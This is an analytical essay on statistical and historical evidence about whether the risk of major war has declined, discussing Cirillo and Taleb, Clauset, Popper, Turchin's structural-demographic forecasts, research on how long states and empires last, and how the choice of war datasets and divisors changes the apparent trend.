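When they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution directly to these figures, the average came out as infinite, as it does in Clauset's model. This is impossible, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Their solution was to stretch the scale. If *H* is the world's population, *L* the smallest toll they include and *Y* the toll of a given war, the stretched toll is

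*L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)).

This stretching barely changes the figures for most wars. The figure for the Second World War rises from 228 million to 232 million. A war that killed half of humanity, or 3.6 billion people, would count as 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would count as 33 billion. A war that killed everybody would lie at infinity, so the stretched scale has no upper limit and the standard methods for extreme events apply. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail on this scale and converted the result back to real deaths, which gave them a finite average.

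They call this average the "shadow mean" because it cannot be seen in the data alone. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, adjusted for population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice that. When the minimum is 50,000 deaths, the shadow mean is nearly three times the recorded average. The recorded average is lower because most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution miss the largest events.

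With the published parameters, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any in the past two thousand years. It may be right to include such wars, since modern weapons make them possible. But the estimate assumes that the pattern among wars that killed up to 19% of humanity continues smoothly to wars that would kill 50% or 90%, and there is no historical data to test this against.

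### The gaps between large wars

Cirillo and Taleb argue against the long peace mainly from the timing of large wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, unadjusted for population, began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. If such wars start at a constant rate of one every 93 years, sixty years will pass without one about half the time. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the sixty years before they wrote were "highly insufficient" to show that the probability of such a war had fallen.

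The 93-year average is questionable, though, because the world's population grew so much over the period it covers. A war that killed 5 million people had to kill one person in forty in the first centuries of Cirillo and Taleb's data, when the world had about 200 million people, but fewer than one in four hundred in 1939. Averaging over two thousand years therefore makes such wars look rarer than they had become by the twentieth century, and makes a recent gap look less surprising. After adjusting for population, Cirillo and Taleb found an average gap of 35 years. At that rate, sixty years would pass without such a war about 18% of the time.

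For the period since 1500, where the records are better, Cirillo and Taleb tested whether large conflicts follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. The gaps between conflicts had roughly the right spread, one gap did not help to predict the next, and the test did not reject equal rates in different parts of the period. But *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, their less technical account, plots the number of conflicts in every twenty years since 1500 and shows it clearly rising. They suggest that this may be because recent conflicts are more likely to be recorded. If so, the apparently constant rate of large conflicts might also be partly due to incomplete records, since better record-keeping could offset a true fall.

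The less technical paper also explains why heavy tails make it so hard to establish that violence has fallen. An average becomes more reliable as observations accumulate, but extremely slowly when the tails are heavy. Taleb calculated that for a distribution in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, a reliable average takes about ten trillion times as much data as it would for a bell curve. Many years without an enormous war also do little to rule one out, though a single such war is enough to show that they can happen.

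### Objections to the long record

The economist Michael Spagat (2017) reviewed the dispute in a lecture, *Pinker versus Taleb*. He objected first that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data. Their methods seemed fairly robust to errors, he said, but other researchers needed to see the list of conflicts before they could have much confidence in the findings. Compiling twenty centuries of conflicts involves hundreds of decisions about what to include and whose figures to use.

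He also objected that they had never compared the years before 1945 with the years after. A coin might land heads 250 times in its first 500 tosses, then change somehow and land heads 35 times in the next 50. Over all 550 tosses there are 285 heads, and a fair coin would stray at least that far from an even split about 40% of the time, so a test of the whole series would not detect the change. A test of the last 50 tosses alone would detect it, because a fair coin gives a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. A single test over two thousand years of war could miss a recent change in the same way. Clauset avoids this problem by looking specifically at the years after the Second World War.

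To examine the post-war years, Taleb's follow-up note, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, simulated 100,000 histories that each began with the Second World War and continued with about 206 conflicts drawn from an unchanging distribution. Taleb fitted a straight line to the death tolls in each. In the real data, the line fell by about 156,000 deaths per conflict, less than 0.4 standard deviations from no trend. Researchers usually require about two standard deviations to call a result significant.

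However, this test could hardly have detected any improvement. If each of the 206 later conflicts had killed only 10,000 people, the line would have fallen by just 32,000 deaths per conflict, because one high point at the start of a long flat series barely tilts the line. Taleb's method would therefore have shown nothing remarkable even if large wars had disappeared after 1945. The result shows that straight lines summarise heavy-tailed data poorly, but it is almost no evidence about whether the risk of war has changed.

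### Did Pinker overlook heavy tails?

Cirillo and Taleb accuse Pinker of building a theory of why violence has fallen without first establishing that it has. Around 2012, Pinker had already answered a similar charge from an earlier essay by Taleb. He pointed out that his chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen pages on the heavy-tailed sizes of wars. He also denied claiming that average war deaths had changed, since the power laws that researchers usually fit to wars have no calculable average.

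Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, complains that professors tell him there is nothing new in the idea of heavy tails, which he calls fat tails, and then keep using statistics that heavy tails make unreliable. He thinks anyone who accepts the idea should overhaul their statistical methods and the kinds of decision they base on them.

This is a fair criticism of some uses of graphs of battle deaths. A line that begins just after the Second World War would probably fall even if the odds of war had stayed constant, and acknowledging heavy tails elsewhere in the book does not make the line better evidence. The criticism is weaker against Pinker's observation that the great powers have stopped fighting one another. That observation is about how often such wars begin, and one enormous war does not make a count of wars unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb themselves direct their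 warning about descriptive statistics at quantities such as death tolls, as distinct from yes-or-no outcomes. The difficulty with the count is that there were never many great-power wars.

They also argue that it is incoherent to say that violence has fallen but the risk of extreme events may not have. In a heavy-tailed distribution the extremes largely determine the average, so anyone unsure about the extremes must also be unsure about the average. This is correct if "violence" means the expected number of deaths. Pinker can still say that wars between great powers have become less frequent, as long as he doesn't infer that fewer people will die. He mostly respects this limit in his reply, where he declines to call the world safer overall. Readers who conclude from his book that a catastrophic war is unlikely need more evidence than the frequency of wars.

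### "No change shown" and "no change"

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that the record of wars has not shown a fall in the odds of a great war with the stronger claim that the odds have not fallen. The analyses by Clauset and by Cirillo and Taleb support the first claim, although other researchers have since run tests that do find a change. None of this work establishes the second claim.

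Cirillo and Taleb move between a modest conclusion and a strong one. In their technical paper they write that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", but a few pages later they write that over the last 500 years humanity "has shown to be as violent as usual". In their less technical paper they concede that "we cannot say" whether we live in a more peaceful era, yet they state in the summary that there is "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk". The strong version has spread further. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, cites their work for the claim that a relative peace of a few decades "means nothing statistically". Even on their own figures, such a peace is slight evidence that the rate of great wars has fallen, because a long gap is more likely if the rate has fallen than if it hasn't.

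Clauset is more careful. A statistician who joined him on a panel wrote on a University of Oslo page that Clauset was "not yet" rejecting the hypothesis of no change, which leaves open that he might later. Clauset told Nautilus that he considers himself an optimist and sees reasons to believe that the risk of large wars among some nations is falling. But he writes in his chapter that any change since the Second World War cannot have been dramatic.

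The counts of large wars don't justify that last claim. The rate after 1940 was about half the earlier rate, but with only 24 large wars in total, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about a seventh of the earlier rate to about a third above it. These data therefore cannot exclude either a dramatic fall of six-sevenths or a modest increase.

Spagat likewise argues that if we began with the hypothesis that the risk of war has been declining since 1945, and tested it against the same data, we would probably fail to reject that too. In an early draft that Spagat quotes, Clauset himself reported "a statistically unusual reduction in the frequency of large conflict" after the Second World War, offset by more small ones. Spagat concludes that dates and death tolls alone leave the debate nearly even, slightly favouring decline.

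When the evidence doesn't settle which of two hypotheses is right, people often favour the one they tested. A forecaster does this by assuming that the old rate of great wars still holds because no test has rejected it. That may be sensible for someone who must decide whether a country can safely dismantle its defences, since wrongly expecting peace could be disastrous. It makes less sense for someone who only wants the most accurate probability, who should give some weight to the old rate and some to a lower one.

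Caution can also do harm, because exaggerating a danger can help to start a war. Pinker agrees that a country would be reckless to disarm because it believed war had become impossible, but he considers it equally reckless to prepare for every unlikely disaster. He blames such thinking for the Iraq War, which American leaders justified partly by the fear of an Iraqi nuclear bomb.

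## The views that history has no laws, or has cycles

Statisticians who study great wars have very few cases to work with. Some philosophers and historians think more data would hardly help, because human history is a single process whose conditions keep changing. Other scholars have looked for more cases among the hundreds of states that rose and fell in earlier centuries, and some believe these states follow patterns regular enough to forecast.

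### Popper's argument

Karl Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. It criticises "historicism", his name for the belief that social science can discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course, and its main target is Marxism.

A law, in Popper's sense, means that a given result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is only something that happened in a particular place over a particular period. Popper accepted that trends exist and that scholars can explain them. But any explanation of a trend includes the conditions it depends on, and he thought historicists forgot that the trend will last only as long as those conditions do.

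Popper also argued that nobody can test a law on a single case, and that the history of humanity is a single case. He wrote that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help someone predict that it will become a butterfly. A person who has watched other caterpillars can predict it easily. Theories of historical cycles are attempts to find other cases by comparing civilisations with one another.

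By 1957 Popper had decided that these points showed only that historicism was a poor method, and he offered a refutation in the book's preface. According to Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, that nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, and that therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge is unpredictable, according to the philosopher Richard McDonough, because predicting a discovery would require knowing it before we came to know it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, for example, so nobody who wrote about the future of war in 1930 could have allowed for the weapons that have since dominated relations between the great powers.

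*Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces a passage from the preface in which Popper limits his argument to developments that new knowledge might influence. He accepts predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. A demographer in 2010 could predict quite accurately how many Americans would be in their twenties in 2020, because nearly all of them were already at least ten years old. People can also expect a discovery without knowing what it will be, as companies do when they pay for research.

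Popper's reasoning therefore works best against claims of certainty, such as the claim that history must end in socialism or universal peace. One can still reasonably put the probability of a world war before 2100 at 15%, but such a forecast should allow for inventions nobody has thought of, and more so the further ahead it goes. Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. If that is right, Popper's refutation fails against Marx, and it fails against Pinker and Gat for the same reason.

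In *Large predictions in history* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Little considers two ways of predicting large historical changes and finds neither promising, for reasons that don't rely on claims about future knowledge. One way is to start from a known mechanism, as a biologist does when projecting how a disease will spread through an isolated population of birds. The other is to start from a robust trend. If more and more people are moving to the dry south of Utah, for example, there will probably be water shortages in a few decades. His examples suggest that the difficulty is the number of outside influences, since few affect an isolated flock or a desert county, but almost anything might affect whether the great powers go to war.

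### Whether the past has a direction

The philosopher John Gray accepts that science makes progress, because each generation can build on what the last one learned, but he denies that ethics and politics work the same way. He argues that a society can lose within a few years what it took generations to gain, and he often cites the return of torture to official American practice after 2001. In a 2015 *Guardian* article attacking Pinker, Gray compared statistics of declining violence to charms that people consult for reassurance.

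Pinker and Gray both say that moral gains can be reversed. They disagree about how often this happens, and Gray offers no estimate. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802, which fits Gray's view, but the second abolition, in 1848, has lasted, which fits Pinker's.

In a 2018 article criticising Gat, Mueller, Goldstein and Pinker, the sociologist Michael Mann examined the record of wars and found no general decline, only wide variation between periods and regions. Rich northern countries became peaceful at home after 1945, while wars continued in the global South, often with northern weapons or troops. His book *On Wars* (2023) covers ancient Rome and China through to the present, and stresses how often rulers have gone to war out of ideology, anger or miscalculation. If Mann is right, a falling global average has no single cause that we could expect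 to continue. But he allows for a lasting change within one region, which is most of what Gat's argument requires.

Many historians of violence also dislike Pinker's narrative of decline. Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale collected their criticisms in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021). One is that Europeans inflicted enormous violence on their colonies during the centuries in which they were supposedly growing gentler, and often justified conquest as a way of spreading civilisation. This matters for forecasting because a writer who already knows how things turned out can find a path to the present in almost any past. A historian of Europe writing in 1942 would have picked out different events, and they would have led just as naturally to total war.

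### Turchin's reply to Popper

Peter Turchin, who began as a biologist studying animal populations, thinks historians gave up on general theories too soon. He calls his alternative cliodynamics, after Clio, the muse of history. In *Toward Cliodynamics* (Turchin, 2011), he concedes that the future is unpredictable in principle. He argues that history could still have laws, because meteorologists cannot forecast the weather more than 7 to 10 days ahead even though they understand the physics behind it.

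Turchin thinks the main use of prediction in science is to test theories. If one theory implies that wages in some past society were falling and another implies that they were rising, historians can search the archives to find out which is right. He calls this retrodiction. It is a good answer to the objection that history cannot be a science. It is less helpful for predicting the next 73 years, because a theory can pass such tests and still be as useless for long-range forecasts as the physics of weather.

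Turchin also denies that societies are too complicated to have regularities. He says forests are at least as complicated, yet the population of the larch budmoth, a moth whose caterpillars strip larch trees, peaks in the Swiss Alps every 8.5 years. Popper could have used the same example, because the outbreaks later stopped. In 2007 Jan Esper and colleagues reported that tree rings showed them recurring for about 1,200 years, but that none had occurred since 1981, probably because the climate had warmed.

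One of Turchin's historical regularities also stopped holding. He lists 65 states before 1800 that ruled more than a million square kilometres, and over 90% of them lay in or beside the belt of dry country that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. All but one of China's fourteen unifications came from the north, on the edge of the steppe. But the British Empire, the largest in history, began on an island far from that belt. Ocean-going ships, guns and industry had changed the conditions for building empires, much as Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge would lead us to expect.

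### Structural-demographic theory

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the best-known theory in cliodynamics in a 1991 study of early modern revolutions. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds up slowly until a sudden event releases it. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, accept that the triggers may be impossible to predict but argue that researchers can measure the pressure.

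The pressure comes from ordinary people, the elite and the state. When wages grow more slowly than the economy, most people become relatively poorer and easier to mobilise. Owners and employers keep the difference and grow richer, and more people rise to join them. Eventually there are more aspirants than elite positions, and some of those who miss out turn against the established order. Meanwhile the state runs up debts and loses the public's trust. Goldstone and Turchin regard competition within the elite as the most important of these pressures, because a hungry population without leaders may riot but seldom overthrows a government.

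Turchin multiplies the pressures together to get a Political Stress Indicator:

stress = popular hardship × elite competition × state weakness

- Popular hardship is (1/*w*) × the urban share of the population × the share aged 20 to 29, where *w* is the typical wage divided by GDP per person.
- Elite competition is (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*), where *ε* is average elite income divided by GDP per person, *e* is the elite's share of the population and *s* is the share employed by the government.
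- State weakness is national debt divided by GDP, multiplied by the proportion of people who distrust the government.

Data on elites are scarce, so the model calculates their income from wages. If *λ* is the share of the population that works, the fraction of GDP left after wages is 1 − *wλ*. Dividing this among the elite gives *ε* = (1 − *wλ*)/*e*, which makes elite competition equal to *e*²/(*s*(1 − *wλ*)). Doubling the size of the elite therefore quadruples this part of the index. A fall in wages initially reduces competition, because each member of the elite receives more, and increases it only as more people join the elite. This fits Turchin and Korotayev's remark that many of history's golden ages were golden only for the elites.

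Because the index is a product, it can climb very quickly. If relative wages fall by a fifth, debt doubles as a share of GDP, and distrust rises from 40% to 80%, the index rises fivefold, even if elite competition stays the same. The index can show that pressure is increasing, but it has no scale that converts it into a probability, so a fivefold rise does not mean that a revolt is five times as likely.

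### The forecast of 2010

Turchin recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020) that whenever he spoke about past societies, someone asked where we are in the cycle now. He began collecting American data in about 2006, and the results scared him. In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected of the next decade, and he replied that it was likely to bring "growing instability in the United States and western Europe".

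Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago* quotes the reasons he gave in his letter. Instability had spiked in the United States around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could be due around 2020. The economy was entering a dip in the Kondratiev wave, a supposed cycle of growth lasting 40 to 60 years. The number of people in their twenties was about to grow rapidly.

Turchin and the historian Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in January 2020, using an archive that counts protests in over 200 countries. It defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people, and a riot as a violent clash involving more than 100. Both had become about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the pattern was the same in Britain. The count ended in 2018, so it doesn't include the 2020 protests after the murder of George Floyd, which were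 among the largest in US history.

The forecast deserves credit because protest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before 2010, depending on the country, and extending that trend would have given the wrong prediction for the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev contrast their success with Pinker's *Better Angels*, although most of that book is about killing rather than demonstrations.

How much Turchin's successful forecast supports his theory depends on how likely protest was to rise anyway. By 2010 protest was so rare that it could hardly fall further. If a rise was certain were the theory right, and had a 50% chance were it wrong, someone who had given the theory a 20% chance of being right should have raised that to 33%. A tenfold rise was much less likely than a small one, but Turchin had not forecast the size.

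The result is harder to interpret because protest also rose after 2010 in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model, and in Britain, whose model dates from 2017. Earlier peaks had come at different times in different countries, so it would be surprising if slow domestic pressures caused unrest in five countries at once. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, would explain the timing more easily. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases.

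The unrest also took a different form from the kind the theory was built to explain. Goldstone's original cases include the English Civil War and the French Revolution. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev left revolutions and major government crises out of their count because mature democracies have too few of them to show a trend. That is sensible for measuring protest, but it means the forecast has been tested mostly on demonstrations.

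### What would count as a failure?

In *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, a review of Turchin's book *End Times*, Davies (2023) argues that Turchin "lucked out". *Nature* had invited its contributors to speculate, and the United States was already under strain from the financial crisis and political polarisation. Davies also accuses the book of relying on a model it barely explains. That complaint is fair to the book but doesn't apply to the research, since Turchin and Korotayev published their equations, data and code.

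Davies's objection to the caveats is stronger. According to the book, poverty and a surplus of elites lead to revolution only if there are also enough radicals and the masses are organised. He wonders whether this amounts to finding that politics becomes unstable when it is unstable. Each added condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute. If the 2010s had been calm, its defenders could have said that there were too few radicals or that the masses were not organised.

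The stated date of the forecast has also changed. In 2020 Turchin and Korotayev wrote that the forecast concerned the whole decade, not a particular year. But in the abstract of a 2023 paper, reproduced on *War and Conflict*, a page of Turchin's website, Turchin and Daniel Hoyer say the theory successfully forecast, ten years ahead, an outbreak of American instability in 2020. The stated reasoning has changed too. The forecast in the letter to *Nature* was based on counting the years since the last outbreak, but in the 2020 article Turchin and Korotayev warn against this and attribute the forecast to the stress index. They say that the fifty-year cycle is not part of structural-demographic theory. The cycle skipped a spike expected in the United States around 1820, and Chinese records show no sign of it.

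Turchin distinguishes forecasts, which try to predict what will happen, from projections, which work out what a model implies if its assumptions hold. In the model in *End Times*, for instance, American violence grows through the 2020s, dies down as people tire of it, and returns around 2070 unless reforms stop wealth flowing from the poor to the rich. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. The distinction is useful as long as authors don't count a projection as a successful forecast when it comes true and as a mere projection when it doesn't. The historian Bret Devereaux complains in *Fireside Friday* (2021) that Turchin has called prediction overrated, yet is quick to make predictions to journalists.

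Turchin set a better example in late 2023 by publishing two hypotheses about the war in Ukraine before its outcome was known. One, based on economic power, predicted a Ukrainian victory, and the other, based on casualty rates, predicted a Russian one. He will compare them with the evidence once the war is over and reliable figures are available. In their paper, Turchin and Hoyer likewise call for testing structural-demographic theory on future unrest in many countries, and say the theory is likely to fail in many ways.

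Such tests would also help with a weakness in the historical evidence. Turchin and Korotayev list 21 studies, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and nearly all of them start from a known crisis. Finding high pressure before each crisis does not show that pressure predicts crises, because it may have been just as high at times when no crisis followed. One exception is the study of Britain in the age of the Chartists, whose mass movement for the vote did not lead to revolution.

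*Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) compares modern countries that collapsed with countries that didn't. Collapse here includes revolutions, banking failures and currency crises. Given one country of each kind, the paper's structural indicators rank the one that collapsed as more at risk 93% of the time. The danger signs were usually present at least ten years earlier, but countries at risk showed no detectable drift towards a breaking point. They stayed at risk for years or decades until something from outside, such as the Arab Spring, set off the collapse. This supports Goldstone's distinction between pressures and triggers, but casts doubt on the idea that the pressure builds until it must be released. The indicators also missed the 1997 financial crisis in South Korea and Indonesia, which spread from abroad, and the coups in Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2014.

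All this work relies on an analogy with gases. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to predict because individual differences cancel out, as long as the molecules move more or less independently. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) argues that people's fates are often correlated, so a large population behaves like a much smaller number of independent units. A million farmers who depend on the same rains may be little safer than a thousand. Deaths in war are even harder to predict because their distribution has a heavy tail.

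### One curve for every empire

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, make an even bolder claim than Turchin's. They fitted the same curve to the territory of fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. If *x* is an empire's area and *t* is the time since its peak, the area changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *r x* (1 − e^(*αt*)).

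Here *r* sets how fast the empire can expand, and *α* sets how fast the burden of running it accumulates. The empire grows before the peak, when *t* is negative, and shrinks afterwards, when the bracket is negative. Roman and colleagues call the growing burden the "chronophage", or time-eater.

The curve fits the data closely, but it could not have shown that an empire might escape decline, because all fourteen empires had already lost most of their territory and the formula makes decline certain for any positive *α*. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data in a way that favours the theory, removing some abrupt losses as probable quirks of record-keeping. One of these, the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822.

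They measure the burden differently in each case: by the number of colonial officials for Britain, government spending for Qing China, and the square root of GDP for Nazi Germany. The number of British colonial officials grew by 5–7% a year, close to the fitted value of 7%. But with such a free choice of measures, it is not hard to find one that grows at the right speed.

A larger study, *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025), found no such common pattern among 168 empires, whose size it measured roughly by the number of modern countries each one covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones usually shrank before they ended. Even where different societies follow similar paths, the causes may differ. In *Self-organized Collapse of Societies*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2025) produced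 a variety of collapses with a model that includes economic growth and social reactions to it but no elites or officials.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. The lifespans averaged about 220 years and fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if every empire had the same chance of ending each year, however old it was. Ciliberti found the same pattern, with an average of 298 years. An exponential distribution with that average has a median of 207 years, close to the actual median of 210.

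Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending depends on its age. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates the risk of death at each age, on two datasets of 324 and 291 pre-modern states. In both, the risk rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off. The yearly risk of death in humans rises much faster, doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study.

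Some writers expect the opposite, that the longer a human institution has survived, the longer it will probably go on surviving. *Theories and Models* describes this as an idea of Mandelbrot's that Taleb later generalised. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott put a similar argument into a formula. If there is nothing special about when we observe a state, its chance of lasting at least another century is its age in years divided by that age plus 100.

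The table shows what these views imply for a young state and an old one. The constant risk is based on Arbesman's average of 220 years. The rising risk is an invented example with almost the same average, in which the yearly risk climbs steadily from 0.2% for a new state to 0.6% at age 200 and then stays there.

| Chance of surviving the next 100 years | State aged 10 | State aged 200 |
|---|---|---|
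| Constant risk (Arbesman) | 63% | 63% |
| Risk rises for 200 years, then levels off (Scheffer and colleagues) | 73% | 55% |
| Chances improve with age (Gott) | 9% | 67% |

If the risk is constant, a state that has lasted 200 years faces the same risk as a new one and can expect another 220 years on average. If the risk rises as in the example, the older state faces a higher risk than a new one and can expect about 167 more years. The risk stops rising at 200 years, an age the United States, at 250, has already passed. Headlines such as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) wrongly make that age sound like an expiry date.

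It is not clear which pattern is right. Luke Kemp, who compiled the larger of Scheffer's datasets, objects that Arbesman's sample stops in AD 600 and omits many earlier empires. That cannot fully explain the difference, because Ciliberti's much larger sample also fits a constant risk. The choice of cases may matter more. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists 30 societies that Kemp excluded because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. They include Elam and Venice, which are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Excluding long-lived states makes the risk at older ages look higher. States that lasted only a few years are also the least likely to have left any record, so the risk at young ages looks lower. Both biases would produce a risk that rises with age, so part of Scheffer's result may come from the way the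 records were made.

Scholars also disagree about when a state ends. Kemp's dates can mark anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that replaced one ruling family with another, and he counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an ending. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one continuous empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) observes that most societies in history did not die out but went through a fundamental, often violent, political change.

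A forecaster would learn more from knowing why some states last longer than others. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that how a state is organised makes very little difference. But Kemp now thinks, according to NZCity, that inequality makes states fragile, while democracy and inclusive institutions help them last.

Another possible guide is how quickly a society recovers from shocks. In Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp describes evidence that the early farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before their societies collapsed. The Pueblo crises came around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or about 195 years apart on average. But the gaps ranged from 140 to 255 years, so a prediction based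 on the average could have been wrong by more than 50 years. Slower recovery would be a more useful warning if anyone could detect it in time. *Candidacy and Trigger* looked for a similar loss of resilience in modern countries and found none.

Scheffer's data end in 1800, before industry, nuclear weapons or mass democracy. He told the University of Exeter that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the forces that destabilised earlier ones. Kemp is less sure that the pattern extends to today's world as a whole. The end of a state is also a poor proxy for a world war. Austria-Hungary broke up at the end of the First World War, but the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, dissolved in 1991 without a war between the great powers.

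## What is counted and how it changes the trend

Scholars who study the rise and fall of states get different results partly because they disagree about when a state has ended. Definitions matter just as much in the study of war. Using Project Mars, a list of conventional wars since 1800, Spagat and colleagues found that almost one and a half times as many soldiers died in battle each year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century. In the same data, battle deaths fell by more than half as a share of world population.

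### Deaths in total or per head

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Is War Declining?*, distinguishes three measures of a war's size. Severity is the total number of battle deaths. Intensity is that total as a share of the combined pre-war population of the countries at war, and prevalence is the total as a share of world population. The Second World War was the most severe war in history, but three wars since 1816 were more intense: the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s, and the Iran–Iraq War. Pinker ranks the Second World War only ninth among violent events by share of humanity killed, behind events such as the Mongol conquests and the Middle Eastern slave trade. But that slave trade lasted about twelve centuries, and the Second World War killed a larger share of humanity per year than any other violent event in the past thousand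 years.

World population has grown about eightfold since 1800, so dividing war deaths by it makes recent wars look much smaller beside older ones. Braumoeller tried all three measures on the past two centuries and found no change in severity, no trend in intensity, and a barely significant fall in prevalence after the Second World War.

Pinker prefers deaths per head because they allow comparisons across thousands of years and between states of different sizes, according to National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*. Braumoeller considers the measure flawed. In *An End to War?*, the Mershon Center's summary of his project, he argues that a fall in deaths per head only means that population has grown faster than war deaths, and that it would be shocking if war deaths had grown as fast.

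Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes every person adds equally to the world's violence, wherever they live. If that were true, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He finds little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population, and warns that the division will nearly always produce an apparent decline, even if the process behind wars has stayed the same.

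Spagat and colleagues defend dividing deaths by population by comparing it to homicide rates. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but less than a sixteenth of its rate. Both facts are useful, but someone deciding where it is safer to live would want the rate. The comparison supports using deaths per head to measure risk, and Clauset accepts that such figures have their uses, but it doesn't address his objection about causes. If wars kept killing 100,000 people a year while the world's population doubled, the average person's risk would halve even though nothing about war had changed.

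Richardson took a position between the two. His theoretical model implied that, if people's tendency to fight stayed constant, the number of wars would rise in proportion to world population raised to the power 0.57. Population more than doubled between 1820 and 1949, so the number of wars should have grown by roughly half or more, but it fell slightly. Richardson thought this suggested that humanity had become less warlike, but that the difference could be due to chance.

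### Wars per year or per pair of states

Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight. This lowers later rates even more than dividing by population does, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. Correlates of War lists 23 states in 1816, which make 253 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528. If the number of wars per year had stayed the same, the number per pair would have fallen by almost 99%. Clauset therefore objects that this measure, too, would show a decline even if Richardson was right that the process producing wars does not change.

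Most of those pairs could hardly fight each other. Braumoeller's example is Bolivia and Botswana, two small countries on different continents. He weights each pair by political relevance, which is higher if the two countries share a border, lie close together or include a major power. He also counts uses of force, such as missile strikes and armed skirmishes, as well as wars. He told Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that a government that uses force is gambling, because it cannot know how long or how large the resulting war will be.

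The trend depends on the divisor. The raw number of uses of force stayed fairly level until the First World War and then rose steadily. When Braumoeller divided it by the number of relevant pairs of states, he found essentially no change over two hundred years. His book *Only the Dead* (2019), however, reports that the rate of clashes with at least 25 battle deaths per relevant pair rose over most of the two centuries and dropped around the end of the Cold War. He found no such drop for larger conflicts, with at least 100 deaths or 1,000 troops in combat.

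Dividing by relevant pairs is the right way to test whether governments have become less willing to fight when they have the chance, but it is unsuitable for forecasting the number of wars. A world with more neighbours and borders may have more wars even if every government is as peaceful as before. The result also depends on the early figures, which come from Correlates of War and cover mostly Europe.

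### Which wars make the list

For years before 1920, Correlates of War counts a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of a certain rank with Britain and France. It lists 23 states in 1816, all of them European except the United States and the Ottoman Empire, while the International System(s) Dataset, which uses looser criteria, lists 135. The main Correlates of War list of interstate wars therefore omits a war between two kingdoms in India or West Africa, and also the British conquest of either.

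Spagat and colleagues counted the wars remaining on the list between 1816 and 1913 and found 16 among Europeans, 12 between a European and a non-European country, and only ten without any European participant. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, although Europeans conquered most of both during that century. It has no war involving China until 1884, although Britain had fought two Opium Wars there by 1860. The list also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars, and its first war is from 1823, so it leaves out the start of the Greek War of Independence and several wars in Latin America.

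Project Mars ignores whether European governments recognised the belligerents, which is the main reason it has 252 wars, against 95 in the interstate list that Clauset used. Most of the additional wars are from the nineteenth century, so the change makes that century look far more violent:

| Nineteenth century compared with the years after 1950 | Correlates of War (interstate) | Project Mars |
|---|---|---|
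| New wars per year | About half as many | Nearly twice as many |
| Battle deaths per year | Just under a third as many | Just over two-thirds as many |
| Battle deaths per year, per head of world population | Slightly fewer | More than twice as many |

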